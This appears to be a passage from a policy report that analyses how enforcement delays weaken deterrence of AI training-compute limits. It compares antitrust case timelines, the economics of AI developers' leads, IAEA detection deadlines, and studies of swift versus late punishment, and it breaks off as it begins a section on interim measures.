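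| Source | Type of case | Average time to decision (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steppe and colleagues | all decisions | 4.5 |
| Steppe and colleagues | cartels, prohibition | 4.5 |
| Steppe and colleagues | other agreements, prohibition | 4.6 |
| Steppe and colleagues | abuse of dominance, prohibition | 5.6 |
| Steppe and colleagues | abuse of dominance, commitments | 4.0 |
| Remedies study | all except cartels, prohibition | 3.8 |
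| Remedies study | all except cartels, commitments | 2.2 |
| Wils | cartels | 5.0 |
| Csiszár | investigations in general | 5 |

The remedies study's averages are probably so much lower because it starts counting later. Steppe and colleagues considered counting from the formal opening of proceedings but rejected this because Commission officials thought it would understate how long cases take. In the Android case, the Commission's part lasted 64 months from the complaint but only 39 from the formal opening. The choice of cases does not explain the gap. The remedies study leaves out cartels, but in the figures from Steppe and colleagues cartels are slightly quicker than other prohibition cases, so leaving them out should raise the average. The later starting point is an inference, since neither Wolters Kluwer nor Hanke, who repeats the two averages, says when the count begins. If it is right,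 45 months and five years are both fair descriptions of the same system.

The longer count is more useful for assessing deterrence, but it is still too short because it leaves out the time before anyone complains and the time spent in court.

Steppe and colleagues also asked lawyers and in-house counsel about the length of cases. Of the 169 who answered, 66% said Commission proceedings take longer than they should, and 6% said the length was appropriate. About one in six attributed the length to complex cases and markets, which require analysing a lot of data. A smaller group, 7%, warned that a shallower analysis would give companies more to challenge in court and could make cases longer overall. The Intel judgments of 2017 and 2022 support that warning.

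### Microsoft in the American courts

American courts moved faster against Microsoft. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998 over the company's efforts to protect its Windows monopoly, chiefly from Netscape's web browser. The trial began five months later. The judge ruled against Microsoft in April 2000 and ordered the company to split in two that June, but suspended the order during the appeal. In June 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly but threw out the break-up. The Justice Department settled that November. A new judge approved most of the terms a year later, and the last appeal, by Massachusetts, failed in June 2004.

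The case reached its main appeal ruling in 37 months, less time than the Commission's formal investigation of Android took, partly because the appeals court sent it straight to its full bench. The judges still thought the case had come late. Just over six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, and they remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". They added that by the time a court can rule, the companies, products and market are likely to have changed dramatically, which makes it harder to find an effective remedy.

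The government's suit against Microsoft could lead to court orders but not a fine. Microsoft did pay in private suits, including $750 million in 2003 to AOL Time Warner, which by then owned Netscape.

Later American cases have taken longer. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling on liability in August 2024. That took 46 months, twice as long as the same stage in the Microsoft case. The judge decided on remedies in September 2025.

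### The books that Anthropic downloaded

One completed settlement directly concerns how AI models are made. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books to build a library it could use for training data. Three authors sued in August 2024 on behalf of a larger group. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and so lawful, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In July he let the authors sue as a class. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any models.

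The lawsuit reached a settlement in less than 13 months. It was filed three and a half years after Anthropic made the first downloads in early 2021, because outsiders had little way of knowing what was on the company's servers. At a discount rate of 15%, the $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 was worth about $750 million at the time of the first downloads. The real figure is probably a little lower, because the agreement spread the payments over about two years.

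Copyright law made the legal stage quick. Under American law, the owner of works registered in time can claim at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, without proving any loss. The class covered nearly 500,000 works, so Anthropic faced possible damages of more than $70 billion at a trial due in December. That gave it a strong reason to settle before the verdict. A company has a reason to wait if it faces only a fixed fine after the last appeal.

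### How typical these cases are

The next table applies the delays in the four main cases to the example breach. Each delay is counted from the conduct, and the last column gives the expected penalty if the $20 billion fine took that long to arrive. The developer's gain from the breach is $9.6 billion.

| Case | Years to complaint, suit or investigation | Years to first ruling against the company | Years to the end | Expected penalty in the example ($bn) |
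|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic books | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 (settlement) | 8.0 |
| Microsoft, United States | 2.9 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Google Android | 2.2 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Intel | about 2 | 6.6 | more than 23 | less than 0.5 |

The breach would be profitable at all four speeds. However, these cases are famous partly because the companies fought them for so long, and a company with less at stake may accept the decision and pay. But the Commission stage of Android took 5.3 years from the complaint, slightly less than the average for prohibition decisions on dominance. The averages cover only the Commission's work, so they can't show whether Android's eight years in court were unusual.

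Most dominance cases that reach a decision end in a deal. Steppe and colleagues counted 26 commitment decisions and 18 prohibitions up to the end of 2022. The deals still took four years on average, and they carry no fine for the original conduct. Failed talks can also lengthen a case. In the dispute over Google's shopping service, the Commission spent more than two years, from May 2012 to September 2014, on settlement talks that failed. By Csiszár's chronology, that case ran from a complaint in November 2009 to a final judgment in September 2024.

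The Commission opened about 100 formal dominance investigations between 2004 and 2024 and dropped 21 of them without a finding, according to Heim's *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Antitrust Jurisprudence*. Around half of those 21 lacked sufficient evidence. In others, the company had changed its conduct or the complainants had settled. Dropped cases can also take years. The Commission investigated Qatari gas contracts from 2018 to 2022 before closing the case.

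The example's 0.8 chance that a fine is imposed and upheld would be far too high for a dominance case, because so many investigations end in commitments or in no finding at all. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over shopping, €4.34 billion over Android and €1.49 billion over advertising contracts. The courts upheld the first fine, reduced the second and annulled the third, which left 79% of the total standing, but that figure covers only cases in which the Commission had already imposed a fine. For a breach of a training limit, 0.8 is plausible only if the breach is easier to prove than an abuse of dominance.

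Breach of a training limit should be easier to prove than a competition violation. An authority enforcing a limit of, say, 10²⁴ FLOP would not have to define a market or measure effects on rivals, so the arguments that occupied the courts in the Android and Intel cases would not arise. The developer could still dispute the authority's estimate of the compute used, or argue that two stages of training were separate runs, each below the limit. Such arguments could decide a case near the limit, but they would not help a developer that had exceeded it tenfold.

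Cartel cases give a rough idea of how much time a simpler rule saves, because the Commission has to prove that competitors secretly agreed to fix prices but not that the agreement had effects. Cartel prohibitions still took 4.5 years on average, only about a year less than prohibitions for abuse of dominance, though their length varied less. The comparison isn't exact, because cartels involve several companies that hide their dealings, while a training run has one developer and leaves records on its machines. Under any rule, though, companies need time to exercise their rights to see the evidence and answer the charges, and a developer's training records would raise the same disputes over confidentiality.

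A simpler rule could also shorten appeals, but Intel went back to court over the new decision and the fine it imposed after the courts had already settled that the payments were unlawful. Suppose an authority decided the example breach on the day the training run began. If the appeals then took as long as Google's and the developer paid only at the end, the expected penalty would be worth $4.8 billion, half of what the developer gained.

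## How soon a developer gains from breaking a training limit

The quickest of the four main cases compared above ended 4.6 years after the conduct began. A developer that breaks a training limit can have a finished model in well under a year. Its gains after that depend mainly on how long rivals take to match the model and on what the developer keeps if an authority orders it to stop.

### From the start of training to the first revenue

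The length of training runs for the largest language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It expects runs to stop getting longer once they reach around nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that each year hardware performance for the same price increases by a factor of 1.35 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so the same money buys about 4.05 times as much effective training as the year before.

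The limit arises because, when a run must finish on a fixed date, starting earlier adds computing time but ties the developer to older methods. If the run lasts L years, the result is proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. This is largest when L = 1/g, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027 (90% range: August 2025 to September 2029). The same trend implies runs of about five months at the end of 2025 and seven and a half months at the end of 2026, so the six-month run in the example breach is realistic. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length would fall below six months, and an authority would have less time to catch a run in progress.

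A developer can use a model internally as soon as training ends, while it is still testing the model for release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the public for four months. A Chinese account of the same statement, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), reports that training had ended by February 2026 and general release came in June. In between, a few partners used the model to strengthen their cyber defences. Four months is probably longer than usual, since Anthropic was waiting for safeguards against misuse, and a developer that had already broken the law might not wait for them.

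Leading developers release new versions every two to four months. The table uses release dates that Epoch AI collected.

| Models | Period | Average interval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | August 2025 to April 2026 | 52 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 to 4.7 | May 2025 to April 2026 | 82 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | June 2025 to February 2026 | 124 |

These intervals are shorter than a long training run. Some runs overlap, and many new versions are probably existing models with more post-training.

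A new model can bring in revenue quickly. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). At that pace revenue doubles in less than six months, about the length of the example's training run. Revenue was up 1,127% from the same quarter a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). Several models and a lot of new computing capacity contributed to that growth, so it doesn't show what a single forbidden model would earn. But the example's extra profit of $6 billion a year is not large for a company whose revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

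### How long a lead lasts

The best-documented measure of a lead is the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first had the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot, a Chinese company, published its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days.

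Other estimates vary with the skill they measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures for general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and defence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

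| Estimate | What it measures | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | cyber skills | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general capability, best open-weight model | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general capability, best American open-weight model | 6 |
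| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests, so the shorter estimates may flatter them.

Leading companies catch up with one another faster. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it 23 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in early 2026. The margins of error are wider than the gaps between these models, so the companies are better described as level for most of that period.

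All these figures count from public release, but companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that many other companies might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Since Anthropic had such a model by February, its lead would be 10 to 16 months, counted from the end of training.

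A lead gained by breaking a training limit could last even longer. Today's followers catch up partly by using more compute, but rivals who obeyed the limit would have to wait for better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model trained with n times the permitted compute stays ahead for ln(n)/ln(3) years. That is about 8 months for a run at twice the limit, 25 months at ten times and 50 months at a hundred times. The 24 months of extra profit in the example breach correspond to a run at about nine times the limit.

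This estimate is rough. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold a year, which means the lead from a tenfold breach could last from 15 to 40 months. The lead would last longer if algorithms improved more slowly under a limit, as they might if researchers could no longer test ideas at the largest scale. It would be shorter if staff took the developer's methods to rivals.

### Gains that fade and gains that compound

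If a model's only benefit is that customers pay more for it, the gain fades as rivals catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, notes that a task becomes far cheaper once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A developer can therefore stay ahead only with a succession of new models.

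A gain compounds if the model speeds up its maker's own research, because each model then helps to produce a better successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code output is a weak measure of research progress, and Anthropic says that its models can't yet design and train their successors on their own. But by Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, reaching that point is the core of the company's business plan, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that believes this may value a forbidden model at far more than the $9.6 billion in the example.

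Public data show little sign that any leader is pulling away. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leader at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. If the leaders' research were compounding much faster than everyone else's, these gaps should have widened. The lack of a trend is weak evidence, though, partly because the data leave out private models. It is also weak because every major developer now uses AI in its research, which may speed them all up together, whereas under a training limit only the violator would have the stronger AI to help with its research.

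The two kinds of gain imply very different results for an order to stop. Suppose the extra profit begins at month 6, changes at a continuous yearly rate c and ends in year H. With a discount rate r, the share of the gain's present value that the developer has captured by year t is

(1 − e^(−(r−c)(t−0.5))) / (1 − e^(−(r−c)(H−0.5)))

The table compares the example breach, whose profit is level until month 30, with one whose profit halves every six months and one whose profit grows by 50% a year until year 10. The discount rate is 15% in all three cases.

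| Month of the stop | Example breach | Profit halves every six months | Profit grows by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 78% | 90% | 5% |
| 60 | 100% | almost 100% | 21% |

By the time a stop comes at month 24, the developer already has most of a gain that fades over time. If the gain compounds, 95% of its value is still to come, but the stop prevents that 95% only if it also removes whatever is producing the growth. By then, the growth may come from research results or a successor model rather than from the forbidden model.

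Suppose that the forbidden model makes its developer's research 50% faster from month 6. The developer is then one month ahead of where it would have been by month 8, and nine months ahead by month 24. If the speed-up instead doubles every year, the lead is still about one month at month 8 but 16 months at month 24. An authority that acts by month 8 therefore doesn't need to know whether the speed-up is constant or growing, but an authority that acts at month 24 does, and it may not be able to find out from public benchmarks.

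Developers don't always treat every month as decisive. Anthropic delayed training its newest model in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What the developer keeps after a stop

A developer ordered to stop selling a model still has its weights. An authority can order the developer to delete them, but it can't easily check that no copy remains, because even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Deletion achieves little if the developer has already published the weights. The developer can also use the forbidden model to generate training data for a smaller model that stays within the limit. This method, called distillation, preserves part of the forbidden model's ability in a lawful product.

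Research knowledge is even harder to take away. During a large run, staff learn which data and settings work at that scale and which ideas fail, and they can use those lessons in the next lawful run. A developer stopped at month 3 of the example breach would have no customers, but it would still have a half-trained model and some of this knowledge.

Customers may stay with a developer after the model that attracted them is gone, particularly businesses that have built their software around it. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, puts businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue and contrasts the company with AI firms that sell mainly to consumers, who stay out of habit rather than under contract. It conservatively estimates that Anthropic's existing customers spend 40% more each year. At that rate, customers won with a forbidden model who spent $1 billion in the first year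 would spend almost $2 billion in the third, if the developer had a lawful model good enough to keep them. However, Anthropic's weak third quarter suggests that customer loyalty has limits.

The developer also keeps the capital it raises before enforcement. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion shortly before it first filed for a share listing in June 2026, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. One per cent of that valuation is $9.65 billion, about as much as the whole gain from the example breach. If a forbidden model raised investors' valuation of such a company by a few per cent just before a share sale, existing owners would give up a smaller part of the company for the same money. Later enforcement might lower the share price, but the new investors would bear part of that loss, and the company could still spend the cash on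 chips for lawful runs.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, face a similar timing problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made all the non-nuclear parts. They are for a "significant quantity" of material, the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

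An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary lists the matching detection goals, which determine how often inspectors visit. The agency applies these goals to a state unless it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | one month |
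| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | one year |

For the most dangerous materials, the agency's target time for detection is longer than the time a state needs to turn them into bomb parts. A state could finish converting plutonium metal with up to three weeks left before that target. The agency expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but it calls the strength of this effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

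A regulator of AI training could likewise base its deadlines on each site's capacity, assuming that the developer has its code and data ready. The next table shows how long a site would take to reach three of the proposed thresholds with H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
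| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

Monthly inspections, like those for plutonium, would suit a site with 1,000 chips under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or one with 10,000 chips under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the largest sites, only continuous monitoring could reveal a training run before it passed either limit.

Passing the limit brings the developer no profit by itself. Deterrence therefore depends more on a second deadline, the latest date at which the authority can detect the run and still stop it before the gains begin. In the example breach, sales start at month 6. If the authority needs two months to obtain and enforce an order, it must detect the run by month 4, or earlier if the developer can use partly trained versions in its research. The IAEA's conversion times do not include this response time.

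The consequences of missing the deadline also differ. A state that finishes a bomb before inspectors notice has achieved its whole aim, whereas the developer in the example earns another $500 million for each month the authority is late, until rivals catch up at month 30.

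## What studies of swift and late punishment find

The calculations so far assume that a late penalty deters less than a prompt one. When Dušek and Traxler surveyed economists and criminologists who publish on crime, 48% said that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, and another 24% said that it plays a minor one. But when asked about the evidence, 35% knew of none and 22% called it scarce. The few studies give conflicting results, and most of them concern individuals rather than companies.

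### A cheating game with late penalties

Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) describe *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* as the first controlled experiment on the swiftness of official sanctions. They had 296 people play a card game for 28 rounds in a laboratory at Harvard. In each round, a computer drew one of 32 cards, and players earned $1 for guessing it or 40 cents for a wrong guess. In four rounds, players could cheat to guarantee themselves the dollar. Each time a player cheated, $5 also came out of that player's fund for Doctors Without Borders, so that cheating had a victim, though only one player's fund in each session went to the charity.

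An investigation followed every act of cheating and caught the cheater one time in four. The penalty was a $1 fine and exclusion from one round, with a wait of one minute, which cost a player about $1.42 including the lost round. Cheating therefore brought in 65 cents on average, compared with 42 cents for honest play. Anyone who cared only about average winnings would have cheated every time, no matter when the penalty came.

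The researchers varied two delays. Players learned the result of the investigation either at once or two rounds later. The penalty then followed either in the next round or two rounds after that.

| Players learned the result | Penalty came (rounds after cheating) | Number of players | Cheating rate | Repeat cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at once | 1 | 66 | 38.2% | 20.0% |
| at once | 3 | 85 | 53.2% | 25.2% |
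| two rounds later | 3 | 69 | 50.4% | 22.2% |
| two rounds later | 5 | 76 | 37.5% | 15.2% |

(The cheating rate is the share of opportunities that players used to cheat. Repeat cheating is the share of the remaining opportunities that they used after cheating for the first time.)

Players cheated least when the result and the penalty both came immediately, and when both came as late as possible. Chance alone would produce gaps as large as those between 53% and the two lowest rates only 2% or 3% of the time. It would produce gaps as large as those between 50% and the two lowest rates 7% or 9% of the time, so those differences are less certain. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, timing had a statistically significant effect only for women.

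Repeat cheating followed the same pattern. Among players who had cheated before, a penalty at the previous opportunity made further cheating more likely. Buckenmaier and colleagues attribute this to a wish to win back the loss.

The experiment is a weak guide to cases that last for years. A session took about 45 minutes, so even the longest delay lasted only a few minutes. All players received their money at the end, so an early fine cost them no more than a late one. Only the exclusion from play took effect at different times. Buckenmaier and colleagues call for further experiments that also delay the payment.

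### Dread and unresolved uncertainty

Discounting can't explain these results, because it implies that cheating should increase steadily with the delay. Other theories hold that people dread a future penalty and feel some of its pain while they wait, so a longer wait can make the penalty worse.

Buckenmaier and colleagues combine the two ideas in a formula. In each round of waiting, the penalty F loses some of its weight through a discount factor δ, while γ measures how strongly people dread a penalty that is one round away. With a one-in-four chance of detection, and if players learn the result at once, the expected cost of cheating is

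(δ + γ) × F/4 for a penalty one round later

(δ³ + δ²γ + δγ² + γ³) × F/4 for a penalty three rounds later

The first term in each bracket is the discounted penalty, and the other terms are the dread a player feels in each round before it. If δ is 0.9, the later penalty is worse when γ is above about 0.44. As the delay grows, the formula's total can rise, fall, or rise and then fall. The experiment would require it to fall and then rise, which it can't do.

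Buckenmaier and colleagues explain the strong deterrent effect of the longest delay by the dread of not knowing whether one has been caught. But suspense alone did little, since players who waited two rounds for the result and then paid promptly cheated half the time. Players who knew the result at once and waited only for the penalty cheated most. The two delays deterred cheating only when combined, and the group that faced both also had the longest total wait, so the experiment can't show whether the combination or the length of the wait made the difference. In their conclusion, the researchers consider the late penalty a more likely cause than the suspense.

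Buckenmaier and colleagues know of only one theory that fits their result. Baucells and Bellezza proposed in 2017 that people gradually adjust to a loss they expect. If so, a penalty at a middling distance may hurt least, but the experiment was not designed to test this. The role of suspense has some independent support. In a 2016 experiment by Kogler and colleagues, which Buckenmaier and colleagues cite, people paid their taxes more honestly when they had to wait for the result of an audit.

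If waiting for a punishment is unpleasant, people should want to get it over with. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, tested this by giving young adults scenarios that varied the type, severity and timing of a sanction. The respondents strongly and consistently preferred immediate sanctions, though the preference was weaker for financial ones. This conflicts with the traditional view that swift punishment deters because it is more unpleasant, which implies that people should prefer to put it off.

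That exception matters for companies, whose usual penalty is a fine. The benefit of paying later may offset some of the dread. The study also measured which timing people would choose for a sanction, not whether they would commit the offence. Someone who would hate a long wait may not think of it before offending.

### Speeding tickets near Prague

Dušek and Traxler studied real offences and real fines. In 2014 the Czech town of Říčany installed speed cameras that recorded every passing car. Missing approvals and then a shortage of staff delayed many tickets by one to three months. From October 2015 the researchers had the town's software put each day's offences in random order, so that the town sent some tickets within four days and others after two to four weeks. The usual fine was about $40.

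Tickets greatly reduced speeding. During the backlog, drivers had been over the speed limit on about 25% of their rides. After a ticket sent between five days and four weeks after the offence, that share fell by 10.8 percentage points. Tickets sent 12 to 16 weeks after the offence had almost the same effect, which was at most about two points weaker given the margins of error. The experts in the survey had expected delay to matter much more. They were told that a ticket sent after one or two weeks reduces the share by 10 points. On average, they predicted a reduction of 15.6 points for a ticket sent within four days and 6.6 points for one sent after four to eight weeks.

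This result is evidence against the idea that people learn less from a late punishment. It is weak evidence about discounting, which has almost no effect over three months. The drivers had also already received a ticket, but a training limit has to deter a developer from its first breach, before the developer has any experience of the authority.

Delay did affect whether drivers paid on time. Among those whose tickets went out between five days and four weeks after the offence, 72% paid within the 15-day deadline. The rate was 5.3 percentage points lower for tickets sent after four to eight weeks and 6.8 points lower after 12 to 16 weeks. Dušek and Traxler think that drivers took a late ticket as a sign that the authority was disorganised and might not pursue them for the money. A very swift ticket may have had the opposite effect, since drivers whose tickets went out the day after the offence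 paid on time slightly more often.

A developer could draw the same conclusion from watching a rival's case drag on. In the example breach, if the fine arrives after three years, the expected penalty is $10.2 billion and the gain is $9.6 billion, so the developer obeys. If slow cases lead it to lower its estimate of p from 0.8 to 0.75, the expected penalty falls below the gain and the breach pays. Delay would then weaken deterrence both because the developer discounts a later fine and because it thinks less of the authority.

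### Slow courts and faster ones

Regional crime data can show how crime responds when court cases take years. Dušek and Traxler knew of only two such studies that came close to an experiment. One used Italian data on property crime from 1999 to 2002 and found that longer trials led to more crime. Simply comparing provinces would be misleading, because crime also slows the courts. The study therefore used each place's distance from its region's main courts, which doesn't depend on how much crime the place has. Distant places tend to belong to smaller courts that work more slowly. The method fails if remote places differ in some other way that affects crime, such as policing.

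Even if the method is sound, the result may reflect the chance of punishment rather than its delay. Under Italian law, a case lapses if the courts don't reach a judgment within a set period, so longer trials make any punishment less likely. The data can't show whether offenders gave less weight to a late sentence or counted on never receiving one.

In the other study, from 2015, Dušek examined a Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure and found only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement.

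A later Italian reform, which merged many lower courts in 2012, had clearer results. Denti and Di Cataldo (2024), in *Equal Justice Under Law?*, compared crime before and after the mergers in areas that the reform affected to different degrees. Criminal courts became more efficient, and property crime and organised crime fell, while violent crime did not change. Denti and Di Cataldo conclude that efficient courts deter "rational" crimes in particular. This is the most encouraging finding for deterring a calculating firm, but they attribute it mainly to more certain punishment. Efficient courts may finish more cases as well as finishing them sooner.

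Andersen reported in 2020 that juvenile offenders in Denmark reoffended more after a change that shortened the time between charges and prison. Dušek and Traxler caution that the change also altered the ages at which offenders entered and left prison, which could explain the result.

Hawaii's HOPE, the best-known programme of swift punishment, began in 2004. It sent people on probation to jail for several days after each detected violation, such as a failed drug test. An early evaluation found less drug use and crime. But the programme changed the certainty and severity of punishment along with its speed, so the evaluation could not isolate the effect of speed. Later trials elsewhere failed to reproduce the results.

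A reform that speeds up cases will usually make punishment more certain too, so a legislator may not need to separate these effects. The distinction matters for the example breach, because the calculation holds p at 0.8 whatever the delay. If long cases also fail more often, as the Italian lapse rule suggests, a delay shorter than 3.4 years would be enough to make the breach profitable.

### What carries over to companies

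The experiments with people don't contradict the discounting formula, but they do suggest that waiting can be a cost in itself. For a company, that cost would include executives' time and worry, dearer borrowing, and customers who avoid a supplier in legal trouble. Suppose these come to d a year from the start of the breach until the fine takes effect. The expected cost of the breach, in today's terms, is then

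p × F × e^(−rT) + (d / r) × (1 − e^(−rT))

As the case gets longer, the first part shrinks and the second part grows. In the example breach, a longer case strengthens deterrence overall only if d is above r × p × F, or $2.4 billion a year. A smaller d still offsets some of the deterrence lost to delay.

| Yearly cost of the pending case | Lag after which the breach pays (years) |
|---|---|
| none | 3.4 |
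| $500 million | 4.7 |
| $1 billion | 7.7 |
| $1.5 billion | never |

Legal fees are unlikely to reach $1.5 billion a year, but lost business might. That sum is less than 2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its October 2026 rate. A company can also end these costs early by settling, and if it breaks a limit in secret, it bears none of them until someone finds out.

Only the people in a company can feel dread. Executives may dread a case that could end their careers or send them to prison. A fine on the company is less personal, and the weaker preference for immediate financial sanctions in Jaynes and Wilson's study suggests that people dread fines less anyway. Executives who leave during a long case also pass much of the worry to successors who had no part in the decision.

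There is little direct evidence on firms. Deterrence research on compliance mostly examines the certainty and severity of punishment and often leaves out its speed (celerity), as *How legal awareness shapes developers’ data compliance behavior* points out. The paper suggests that researchers may see an emphasis on speed as conflicting with caution and fair procedure.

The speeding data include company cars. Late tickets reduced prompt payment less for these than for private cars, and very swift tickets may have increased it more. Both differences are small, and the person who handles a company's fine is often not the driver.

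Pezone (2017), in *The Real Effects of Judicial Enforcement*, used a reorganisation of Italian court districts to estimate that a 10% increase in the average length of civil trials reduces firms' employment by 2.4% to 2.9%. The study concerns how slow courts affect business in general, not how firms respond to penalties.

Research on Italian public works comes closer to the case of AI developers. Contractors there owe a penalty if they finish late, and they can dispute it in the local court. In the model that Coviello, Moretti and colleagues (2013) use, a slow court can make the penalty useless, because a public buyer that expects a long and costly dispute may not claim it at all. Delay can therefore weaken deterrence even if contractors take a later penalty as seriously as an immediate one. An authority that faces a decade of litigation against a wealthy developer could also decide not to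 pursue a penalty, or accept a weak settlement.

None of these studies measures whether companies break rules more readily when they expect a slow case, which would be hard to measure. Share prices could show how much investors fear a fine when an investigation opens, but the effect of timing would be small. At the 8.4% average cost of capital, bringing the example's fine forward from year 8 to year 3 would cost shareholders about $4.3 billion. That is less than half a per cent of $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation before its first share-listing filing, and ordinary daily price movements could easily hide it. Cartel records cover only the cartels that authorities discovered, so they leave out both the companies that obeyed the law and those that colluded without being caught.

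Single cases are also hard to interpret. Google began tying its search app to its app store 14 months after the first European complaint about its shopping service. The pending case in one market therefore didn't keep it from conduct in another that the courts later found unlawful. About a year after the Android complaint, Google had given up the disputed revenue-sharing deals, but it kept the app ties until the Commission ordered it to stop. The Commission later failed to prove the revenue-sharing part of its case in court.

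## Interim measures that stop conduct before a final decision

An interim measure is a temporary order to stop or change conduct, which an authority makes before it has decided whether the company broke the law. A late fine deters poorly because the developer profits from the breach years before it pays. An interim measure reduces those profits, although the case and the fine may still take years.

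### The tests in Europe and the United States

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the European Commission to order interim measures in EU antitrust cases. The Commission must find an infringement at first sight (prima facie) and show that the matter is urgent because waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists a further requirement that the order be proportionate once the Commission has weighed the interests on each side.

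A finding of infringement at first sight takes much less proof than a final decision. Irreparable damage is harder to show, because it means damage that a final decision could no longer undo, as when rivals have already left the market. The Commission eased this condition a little in 2019 with its order against the chip maker Broadcom. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the order made clear that the damage may build up gradually and need not be an immediate threat.

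In the United States, a court usually issues the interim order, called a preliminary injunction. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the applicant must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. It must also show that the balance of hardship favours it and that the order serves the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a restraining order of up to 14 days without hearing the other side, and can extend it once. Congress can relax the test for a particular agency. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, does not have to prove irreparable harm when it asks for an injunction under its own statute. A law that set a training limit could relax the test for its regulator in the same way.

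### Meta and the AI assistants on WhatsApp

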